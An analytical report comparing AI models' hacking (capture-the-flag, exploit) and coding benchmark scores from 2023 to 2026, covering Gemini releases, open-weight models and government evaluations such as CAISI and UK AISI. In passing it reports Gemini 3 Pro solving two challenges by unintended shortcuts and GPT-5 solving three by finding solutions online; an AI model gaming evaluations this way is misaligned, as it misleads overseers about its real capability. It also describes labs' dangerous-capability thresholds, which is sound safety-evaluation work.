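The oldest figures below come from *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on Google's open-weight models that also lists results for Gemini. Most later figures come from *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Google used three capture-the-flag (CTF) sets until August 2025, then replaced them with the "Key skills" benchmark. For the three older sets, the table lists challenges solved in the order InterCode-CTF (out of 76) / Google's in-house set (out of 13) / Hack The Box (out of 13). A dash means no score is listed.

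| Release | Cyber tests | Coding tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | CTF: 28 / 3 / 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | CTF: 62 / 4 / 0 | SWE-bench Verified 34.2% (multiple attempts) | Cyber rose from 1.0 Ultra |
| Gemini 2.0 | Close to 2.5 on the first two CTF sets | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | CTF: 74 / 11 / 1; key skills, hard: 6 of 12 | SWE-bench Verified 67.2% (multiple attempts), 59.6% (single attempt) | Both rose from 1.5 Pro, under loosely matched conditions |
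| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Aug 2025 | CTF: 73 / 13 / 3; key skills, hard: 4 of 12 (revised) | LiveCodeBench 87.6% | Both rose from 2.5 Pro, but only on short coding problems |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | Key skills, hard: 11 of 12 | – | Not comparable with 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verdict only: alert threshold reached | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 issues found in V8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 | 55 issues found in V8; CyberGym reportedly 83.2% | – | Cyber rose from 3.5 Flash |
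| Gemini 4 Argon | ExploitGym 42.0%; SEC-bench Pro 83.4% | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ExploitGym 54.8%; SEC-bench Pro 88.2% | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 65.2% | Both rose from Argon |
| Gemini 4 Neon | SEC-bench Pro 90.5% | Terminal-Bench 4.1: 65.2% | Too close to Carbon to call |

### Three sets of CTF challenges

*Gemini* (2023), Google's first account of Gemini's hacking skills, gives no numbers. It reports that the Ultra model, using a command line, could solve various entry-level challenges, but that every model struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

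Phuong and colleagues tested the Gemini 1.0 models more systematically in 2024. Google later rated InterCode-CTF as easy (college student level), its in-house challenges as medium (graduate student level), and challenges from Hack The Box, a hacking training site, as hard (experienced professional level). Outside researchers rate InterCode-CTF lower, at high-school level.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of the 76 InterCode challenges, or 37%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* cites 29% for Google's 2024 evaluation, so the two figures probably come from different runs or different selections of challenges. Google leaves out challenges that need internet access, and warns that outsiders' InterCode scores are not comparable with its own. The model was weak by either figure. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), it was only marginally ahead of the open-source Lemur-70B-Chat.

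Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 InterCode challenges, but only one more in-house challenge than 1.0 Ultra and none from Hack The Box. *Gemma 2* lists the two models together and mentions no difference in how they were tested, so the improvement on easy challenges is probably real. The improvement did not extend to spotting vulnerabilities in source code. Both models answered three sets of multiple-choice questions, and 1.5 Pro scored higher than 1.0 Ultra on one (58% to 54%) but lower on the other two (56% to 59% and 67% to 74%).

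Google DeepMind found little change between the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models on InterCode-CTF and its in-house challenges, and called both sets largely saturated. Outside researchers had reached the same conclusion about InterCode-CTF in December 2024, when their simple agent solved 95% of it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several hypotheses in parallel, then solved all 13 in-house challenges.

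On Hack The Box, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one challenge and Deep Think solved three, so Google's scores were still near the bottom of the scale when it retired the set. Google had dropped all three sets by the release of Gemini 3 Pro because they added little to the key skills benchmark results.

Coding scores also rose sharply from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* reports increases from 34.2% to 67.2% on SWE-bench Verified, from 30.5% to 74.2% on LiveCodeBench, and from 16.9% to 82.2% on Aider Polyglot, another coding test. Over the same period, the number of in-house CTF challenges solved rose from 4 to 11. An outside group that tested both models also found a marked increase in cyber ability.

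The sizes of these gains are much less certain. Google counts a CTF challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave the 2.5 models between 5 and 30 attempts. *Gemma 2* does not state the number for 1.5 Pro. The two SWE-bench scores come from multiple attempts per task, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's pass@1 scores. With a single attempt per task, 2.5 Pro scored 59.6%.

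### The key skills benchmark

The three older sets could show that a model was unable to carry out a whole attack alone, but not whether it would save a human attacker a lot of work on stages the challenges did not cover. Google DeepMind introduced the key skills benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure that kind of help.

Google's researchers started from intelligence about real attacks, chose a representative set with the help of experts, and worked out which skills an attacker would need. They settled on four:

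- reconnaissance, which means finding and using information about a target
- developing tools for a specific security task
- using common tools, including specialised security ones
- operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an operation

They then matched 48 challenges from an outside company to these skills. Eight were easy, 28 medium and 12 hard, based on the same three levels of expertise as before. Each challenge tests a single task that might slow an attacker down, such as writing an attack for a known vulnerability. The model can run commands and Python scripts, and the harness prompts it to review and adjust its plan. As with the older sets, a challenge counts as solved if the model captures the flag in any attempt.

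| Model and date of report | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 30–50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Aug 2025 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 32–50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | – | – | 11 of 12 | 75 |

Deep Think scored higher than 2.5 Pro on the hard challenges when Google DeepMind compared them on the same revised set. Its reported score was lower than 2.5 Pro's earlier one because Google had made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder between the two reports, which also lowered the scores of older models. Deep Think also beat 2.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench, by 87.6% to 74.2%. This is some evidence that capture-the-flag and software engineering skills rose together, but LiveCodeBench tests code generation, not repairs to a large project. The two models performed about equally on RE-Bench,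 a set of AI research tasks that take a person several hours.

The large number of attempts means that a "solved" challenge may be one the model nearly always fails. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 50 has a 78% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 75 attempts, compared with 22% in OpenAI's 12 attempts and 2% in a single attempt. Google increased the number of attempts to detect rare successes on difficult tasks.

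### How scores feed the alert threshold

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind uses tests called early warning evaluations to check whether models are approaching these levels. Google sets each test's alert threshold well below the critical level, so that if a model stays under the threshold, its successor is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

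Google uses key skills scores in assessing models against "Cyber Uplift Level 1", which concerns help with high-impact attacks. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google tests more often and speeds up work on safeguards. Cybersecurity experts then review the benchmark results, and sometimes the model's actions in individual runs, to decide whether the model has also reached the critical level. Google does not state how many challenges a model must solve to trigger the alert.

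Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold, in June 2025. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, but Google judged that none of the three had reached the critical cyber level. These verdicts are much less informative than scores, because solving six hard challenges and solving eleven both count as "alert threshold reached".

The definition of the level has also changed. For the 2.5 models, help counted as critical if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version of the framework instead defines the level by whether the help would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To judge this, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier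 Safety Framework*, adds a category called Tracked Capability Levels. Verdicts from different versions of the framework are not directly comparable.

### Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the runs and concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, so they counted both as solved. Without those two, the score would be 9.

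Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison because Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts, longer runs and better tools than earlier generations. More attempts can't explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts per challenge in the November comparison, while Gemini 3 Pro had 75. The longer runs and better tools could explain some of the lead. Google had stopped the older models after 40 steps, and only Gemini 3 Pro had a Python tool for Windows challenges, a tool for reading long files and a web search tool.

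Web search is the most worrying of these differences, since browsing had greatly inflated deep research's scores on OpenAI's CTF set. An outside company helped develop Google's challenges, so published solutions are probably harder to find than for old competition challenges. Google could have settled whether search inflated its scores by also reporting a run without it. The cyber improvement is probably real, but its size is unknown, and a coding score for Gemini 3 Pro would not make the results comparable.

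The same report also compares the models on research programming, under more closely matched conditions. Google ran five RE-Bench tasks and gave each model 16 two-hour attempts per task. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three, a less even improvement than the near-doubling on hard cyber challenges might suggest.

Google had expected the key skills set to become too easy and had already commissioned a harder one, called v2, that simulates whole attacks. A model might have to explore a network, exploit one weakness, map what lies behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges. This preliminary result was Google's main evidence that the model remained below the critical level. Because the key skills set is nearly saturated and the v2 score is zero, Google cannot measure a wide range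 of ability between the two.

The published finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't include a score. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policies, quotes the model card as stating that the model, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Both models could have received that result even if 3.1 Pro had become considerably better or somewhat worse at hacking, so its performance can't be compared with another release's.

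### Gemini 4

Google DeepMind compares the Gemini 4 models on public tests that other companies also use. One table includes scores for both Argon and Carbon on three cyber tests and two coding tests.

| Test | Argon | Carbon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 71.0% | +3.0 points |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 54.8% | +12.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | +4.8 |
| FrontierSWE 2 | 55.0% | 61.2% | +6.2 |
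| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.1% | 65.2% | +8.1 |

Google mentions no difference in how it treated the two models, so their scores can reasonably be compared. All five scores rose. ExploitGym is the best cyber evidence because it has 869 tasks, and the gain there is about 111 tasks if Google ran them all. The gain on SEC-bench Pro is only about nine of its 183 tasks. The coding gains fall between the smallest and largest cyber gains, so the table doesn't suggest that either skill improved faster.

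The ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro scores can't be compared directly with the earlier key skills scores, because those two benchmarks use known vulnerabilities in real programs, whereas the key skills benchmark uses prepared challenges with flags. The table also has no SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro score for Argon, and Argon's Terminal-Bench score comes from a later version of the benchmark than version 2.0, which OpenAI and Anthropic used for earlier models.

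Gemini 4 Neon appears in a separate table, with newer versions of some tests. It scored 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, and Carbon had the same score on version 4.0. The newer version or its scoring probably produces higher scores, since the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.6% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1. Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 5.6 points on the old version, while Neon trails it by 0.6 points on the new one, so Neon may be slightly worse than Carbon at this kind of work.

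SWE-sweep, another coding test, suggests the opposite. Google reports two scores for Neon, 39.0% in its developer's own harness and 12.8% in mini-SWE-agent, the simple command-line harness. Carbon scored 9.6% in an unnamed harness. It was probably mini-SWE-agent, because Claude Opus 5.5's score in Carbon's table (3.6%) matches its mini-SWE-agent score in Neon's. If so, Neon gained 3.2 points over Carbon. Comparing Carbon's 9.6% with Neon's 39.0% would instead show a fourfold increase, almost entirely because of the harness.

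Neon scored 2.3 points higher than Carbon on the cyber benchmark SEC-bench Pro, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be due to chance. The page lists coding scores for Gemini 4 Hydrogen (13.5% on SWE-sweep and 57.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1) but no cyber scores.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google trained further to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, through its code security agent CodeMender.

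Flash Cyber's reported score on CyberGym, the set of known vulnerabilities in real software, is 83.2%. Anthropic reported a nearly identical 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gives its models one attempt at each task, while CodeMender could call Flash Cyber up to five times before producing one final report.

The extra calls could make a large difference. Suppose each call is a full attempt at the task and CodeMender always recognises a correct answer. If every task were equally difficult, a model that succeeded on only 30% of single calls would score

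1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 = 83.2%

This is the most that five calls could help. The model's single-call score is probably well above 30%, because some tasks are much harder than others and CodeMender may sometimes choose the wrong answer. Google took its competitors' scores from the competitors' publications instead of running their models in CodeMender. The result shows that a cheap model called several times can compete with a larger one, which was Google's main claim, but it doesn't show which model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

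The comparisons with ordinary Flash models are fairer. Google's Big Sleep team, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, built a test from hard-to-find flaws in programs such as Chrome and Safari. Popa and Flynn report that Flash Cyber did significantly better at pass@1 than 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. It also beat 3.5 Flash at pass@1 on a test drawn from Chrome's system for checking code changes. That test used unpublished vulnerabilities, so none of the models could have memorised them.

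Each model had the same fixed number of calls to search for issues in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber's lead of eight over 3.5 Flash might not hold in a second run, but the specialised model also did better in the other two tests. Google used Opus 4.6, an older model, for comparison because later competing models refused the tasks.

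The launch post gives no score for Flash Cyber's coding or the quality of its repairs, so its cyber gain over 3.5 Flash can't be compared with any change in coding ability. Because Flash Cyber is a further-trained version of 3.5 Flash, running both on Terminal-Bench in the same harness would be an unusually direct test of whether security training also changes general programming ability.

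## What can be compared for open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so outside testers don't depend on the developer for access. The best matched hacking and coding scores come from one such tester, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its tests, open-weight models scored below the best closed models in both fields. The gap in coding looks small on SWE-bench Verified, but on a private coding test it is about as large as the gap in hacking.

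### What the developers publish

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists scores on both the usual coding tests and CyberGym, the set of known vulnerabilities in real software.

| Model | CyberGym | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6% | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| GLM-5 | 43.2% | 77.8% | 56.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% | 76.2% | 54.2% |
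| GLM-4.7 | 23.5% | 73.8% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.3% | 73.1% | 39.3% |

The six models rank in the same order on CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified. Some of that is luck, since only eight SWE-bench tasks separate GLM-5 from Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the lower and higher scorers is more reliable. The two models near 73% on SWE-bench Verified score about half as high on CyberGym as the three near 77%.

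GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 are the closest to a comparable pair. From GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, the CyberGym score rose by 19.7 points, or about 297 tasks if Z.ai ran the full set, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose by only 4 points. Terminal-Bench scores rose by 15.2 points in Terminus-2 and 23.4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, so the CyberGym gain was large compared with the gain on SWE-bench Verified but not compared with those on Terminal-Bench. Z.ai ran SWE-bench with a prompt tailored to GLM-5, which may have favoured the newer model.

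Comparisons with the closed models in this table are less reliable. Both Claude Opus 4.5 scores match Anthropic's own figures, so Z.ai probably copied them. GLM-5 ran CyberGym in Claude Code, so a different harness may partly explain its 7.4-point deficit.

Z.ai's later releases are harder to compare. The Decoder gives GLM-5.1 a score of 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro and says it had the top CyberGym score in Z.ai's comparison, reportedly 68.7%. That CyberGym score is 25.5 points above GLM-5's, but without matching test conditions it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026.

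Some other scores cover only coding. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 64.2% for GLM-4.5, 65.4% for Kimi K2 and 41.4% for DeepSeek R1-0528, all in the OpenHands harness. The coding part of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists nine tests, which don't include SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or any cyber test.

### CyberSecEval measured something else

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a cyber benchmark Meta published in December 2023, tests whether language models write insecure code and whether they agree to help with cyberattacks. Its scores don't belong in a capture-the-flag (CTF) series because neither test requires a model to break into anything.

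For the insecure code test, Bhatt and colleagues wrote a program with 189 rules for recognising 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages. They used it to find insecure lines in public code. They then either gave a model the ten lines before an insecure line and had it continue, or instructed it to write similar code. The same program checked the model's output.

For the other test, security staff wrote sentence fragments, and the team joined them in every possible combination to form requests for help with attacks. A language model then rewrote these into the final 1,000 requests, which were more complex and varied. A second model judged whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. A model therefore does well on this test if it refuses, unlike on a CTF challenge, where refusing scores zero.

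Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30% of cases and complied with 53% of the requests for help with attacks. The first figure is probably an underestimate. When the team checked its detection program by hand, 96% of its warnings were correct, but it found only 79% of the insecure code. Correcting for both errors gives

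30% × 0.96 / 0.79 = 36%

Models with stronger coding ability suggested insecure code more often. Code Llama 34B Instruct, the most capable coding model in the group, passed only 75% of the tests for insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that models better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure ones.

The measure of coding ability makes this finding less convincing. It scores a model's code by how closely the text resembles the original, which always contains an insecure practice. A model that reproduces the original therefore gets a high quality score and fails the security test, which may explain some of the correlation. A separate measure, such as the share of programs that pass hidden tests, would have been fairer.

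### Four open-weight models on Cybench

Meta measured CTF scores for Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and three other open-weight models. Each model had ten attempts at the 40 Cybench challenges. The table also shows results from two of Meta's other tests. In the Hack The Box test, models tried to take over ten practice machines, and Meta supplied the answer to any step they failed so they could continue. The other test is a multiple-choice quiz about hacking.

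| Model | Easy (14) | Medium (18) | Hard (8) | All 40, pass@10 | Hack The Box steps completed | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 (17.5%) | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 (25.0%) | 53.7% | 69.0% |
| CWM | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 (25.0%) | 41.0% | 63.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 (27.5%) | 41.9% | 61.4% |

These results are a poor test of whether models that are better at coding are also better at hacking. Meta's comparison has no SWE-bench Verified scores for the four models, and their Cybench scores are very close. One challenge is worth 2.5 points, but a score of 25% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about seven points. Qwen3-Coder, a much larger coding model with 480 billion parameters, tied with CWM and solved one challenge fewer than gpt-oss-120b, which is not a specialised coding model.

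The ranking also depends on the kind of cyber test. Llama 4 Maverick solved the fewest Cybench challenges but did best on the quiz and completed the most Hack The Box steps, while gpt-oss-120b did best on Cybench and worst on the quiz. Knowing about hacking evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out an attack. No model took over any of the ten machines, and none solved more than two of Meta's 12 private challenges on exploiting compiled programs.

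### CAISI's tests in 2025

CAISI ran the same cyber and coding tests on five open-weight and two closed models. Its December 2025 results therefore allow a much better, though still incomplete, comparison between the two groups.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 46.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
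| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 25.4% |

CAISI doesn't give the number of attempts alongside these figures, but they look like averages over several runs. A single run of 40 challenges can produce only multiples of 2.5%, which most of the Cybench scores are not.

Open-weight models that scored higher on software engineering usually scored higher on cybersecurity too. Excluding gpt-oss, the six models rank in the same order on CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. But gpt-oss is a large exception. It beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 9.5 points on Cybench and trailed it by 12.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A ranking based on coding scores would have put gpt-oss near the bottom of the open-weight models for CTF challenges, where it came first.

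The gpt-oss-120b results also show that Cybench scores from different testers can't be compared directly. Meta counted the best of ten attempts and got 27.5%. CAISI averaged over runs, which normally produces a lower score, but got 49.5%. The most likely causes are differences in the harness and time limit, and the model's tendency in Meta's tests to give general advice instead of attempting the challenge.

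The DeepSeek models allow comparisons within one developer's series:

- From R1 to R1-0528, scores rose by 18.8 points on Cybench, 9.3 on CVE-Bench and 19.2 on SWE-bench Verified.
- From R1-0528 to V3.1, they rose by 4.5, 0.7 and 10.2 points.

Cyber and coding scores both improved in the first step. In the second, coding scores clearly improved, but the cyber gains were small enough to be due to chance.

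Looking up answers probably explains little of GPT-5's lead on Cybench, which was 33.5 points over the best DeepSeek model. CAISI reviewed its transcripts and found three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding a solution online, and none for the two R1 models. Those three solutions would be worth 7.5 points if GPT-5 ran each challenge only once, and less if it had several runs.

NIST's earlier announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cyber, the areas with the largest gap. This shared figure makes the gap look more even than it was. In the December table, the best closed model solved 22% more SWE-bench tasks than V3.1, but over 80% more on each of the two cyber tests.

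The size of the coding gap also depends on who ran the test. Moonshot AI reportedly scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 15.1 points above CAISI's figure. Anthropic's score for Opus 4 is only 5.8 points above CAISI's. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore trails Opus 4 by about one point in the developers' own results and by more than ten in CAISI's.

### Harder tests in 2026

For its 2026 evaluations, CAISI added tests that left more room for improvement. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult CTF challenges from a training site run by Arizona State University. PortBench is a private coding test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another language, and hidden tests check how much of the new program works. The table combines results from the GLM-5.2 assessment and CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

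| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (partly estimated) | – | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 32% | – | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 46% | – | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 48.4% | 38.1% | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 70.5% | 40.7% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
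| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 65.6% | 57.2% | 89.6% | 80.1% |

CAISI ran these tests with simple agents from Inspect, a testing toolkit. It limited how much text each model could read and write, except on ExploitBench, where it limited each task to 300 messages. SWE-bench Verified covered 489 tasks. For the capability scores, CAISI switched off the external safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so blocked requests should not have lowered their results much.

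DeepSeek V4 Pro did not attempt all 285 CTF challenges. CAISI filled in the rest with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI can estimate a model's ability from the challenges it attempted and use that estimate to predict its results on the rest. But the formula represents ability as a single number. If V4 Pro were good at cryptography and bad at exploiting programs, the predictions could be wrong for both kinds of challenge. V4 Pro's score of 32% is therefore less certain than the other scores.

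Vals AI's leaderboard lists V4 Pro at 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 22.8 points above CAISI's score, whereas the two testers' scores for GPT-5.5 differ by only 1.6 points. If V4 Pro had simply memorised the fixes, it should have done well in both set-ups, so the 96.4% more likely depends on something specific to the Vals AI run, such as a larger token budget or a way of looking up the answers. CAISI says its scores tend to be lower than other testers' because of its prompt, harness and token limits.

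The two open-weight models score about the same on both coding tests, but GLM-5.2 solved more CTF challenges. If the estimate for V4 Pro is right, the difference is seven points, or about 21 challenges.

### Is the margin the same in both fields?

GLM-5.2 trails the best closed model by 31.2 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 35.8 on ExploitBench. In coding, it trails by 14.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 38.4 on PortBench. Open-weight models therefore seem closer in coding than in hacking on SWE-bench Verified, but not on PortBench. PortBench is better evidence because its tasks are private, so no model could have trained on them, and because even the strongest model scores well below the maximum.

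Gaps in percentage points get smaller near the top of a scale, so it also helps to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. GPT-5.5 solves 70.5% of the CTF challenges, for odds of about 2.4. GLM-5.2 solves 39.3%, for odds of about 0.65, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3.7 times as high. The next table gives this ratio for each test. The ratio is only a rough guide for ExploitBench and PortBench, which give partial credit.

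| Odds compared with GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.9 times | 4.9 times | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

Neither field has a consistently larger gap. GPT-5.5's lead in coding is tiny on one test and the largest in its row on the other. The results are compatible with equal gaps in both fields, but four tests of one open-weight model can't rule out a moderate difference either way.

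The gap looks slightly different when measured in months. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In overall ability, which also includes mathematics and science, CAISI rates it as equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so it may have been further behind in coding than in cyber ability. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months overall, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

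The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives average success rates on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier. Long attacks may therefore expose a weakness that short tasks miss, though the institute used fewer of them and treats the result as weaker evidence.

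UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data for a general lag of 4 to 8 months. These ranges overlap too much to show that cyber differs from other skills, and the general figure isn't a coding score. The institute also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

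A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap in hacking further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so the set-up or the scoring had probably changed. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but Kimi K3 had no verified success on FrontierCyber, which tests the search for unknown vulnerabilities.

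Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps in the company network and, according to The Decoder, 76.2% on ExploitBench. For an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, the closed models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious result, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The two institutes tested only Kimi K3's cyber skills. A PortBench score would show whether its coding had also improved on GLM-5.2's.

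## Did the two series move together?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) and software engineering scores both rose steeply from 2023 to 2026. From one release to the next, they moved together in 7 of 13 comparable cases, about as often as they would by chance. But when one tester runs many models, those that are good at coding are usually good at hacking too. The two skills are evidently linked, but too loosely for a release's coding gain to predict whether its hacking has also improved.

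### The comparable pairs

The first table lists pairs of releases that can be compared in both fields, including pairs that an outside tester scored. The cyber column uses a CTF set where there is one, and otherwise a test built on known vulnerabilities. The coding column uses a test of work on real software projects. Where OpenAI published only a chart, the entry follows its written description.

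Changes of under five points in cyber or under three in coding count as flat, because chance could easily produce differences of that size. The exact limits matter little, since no published change in the table lies between 4.5 and 12 points in cyber or between 1.1 and 3.7 in coding.

| Developer | Releases | Cyber change | Coding change | Do the signs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep research → o3 | CTF +12 | SWE-bench Verified +1.1 | No, cyber only |
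| OpenAI | o3 → ChatGPT agent | CTF flat | No improvement | Yes, both flat |
| OpenAI | o3 → GPT-5 | CTF flat | SWE-bench Verified +5.8 | No, coding only |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.3-Codex | CTF flat | Monorepo-Bench flat | Yes, both flat |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex → GPT-5.4 | CTF flat | Monorepo-Bench about flat | Yes, both flat |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | CTF from 88% to saturated | SWE-bench Pro about +1 | No, cyber only |
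| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | Cybench +19 | SWE-bench Verified +3.7 | Yes, both up |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Cybench +14 | SWE-bench Verified −0.1 | No, cyber only |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | Cybench 0 | SWE-bench Verified +13.1 | No, coding only |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon → Carbon | ExploitGym +12.8 | FrontierSWE 2 +6.2 | Yes, both up |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | CyberGym +19.7 | SWE-bench Verified +4.0 | Yes, both up |
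| DeepSeek (tested by CAISI) | R1 → R1-0528 | Cybench +18.8 | SWE-bench Verified +19.2 | Yes, both up |
| DeepSeek (tested by CAISI) | R1-0528 → V3.1 | Cybench +4.5 | SWE-bench Verified +10.2 | No, coding only |

Two of these pairs are less closely matched than the rest, because GLM-5 used a tailored coding prompt and Opus 4.6 was run with more reasoning effort than its predecessor.

The Gemini row uses ExploitGym in place of a CTF set because it works similarly. The model must retrieve a hidden flag (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

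Most other pairs fail because a score is missing or because the test conditions changed.

| Rejected pair | Reason |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | Different attempts and task sets |
| o1 → deep research | New coding harness |
| Deep research → GPT-4.5 | No coding score stated |
| o3 → o4-mini; GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4 mini | Smaller versions, not successors |
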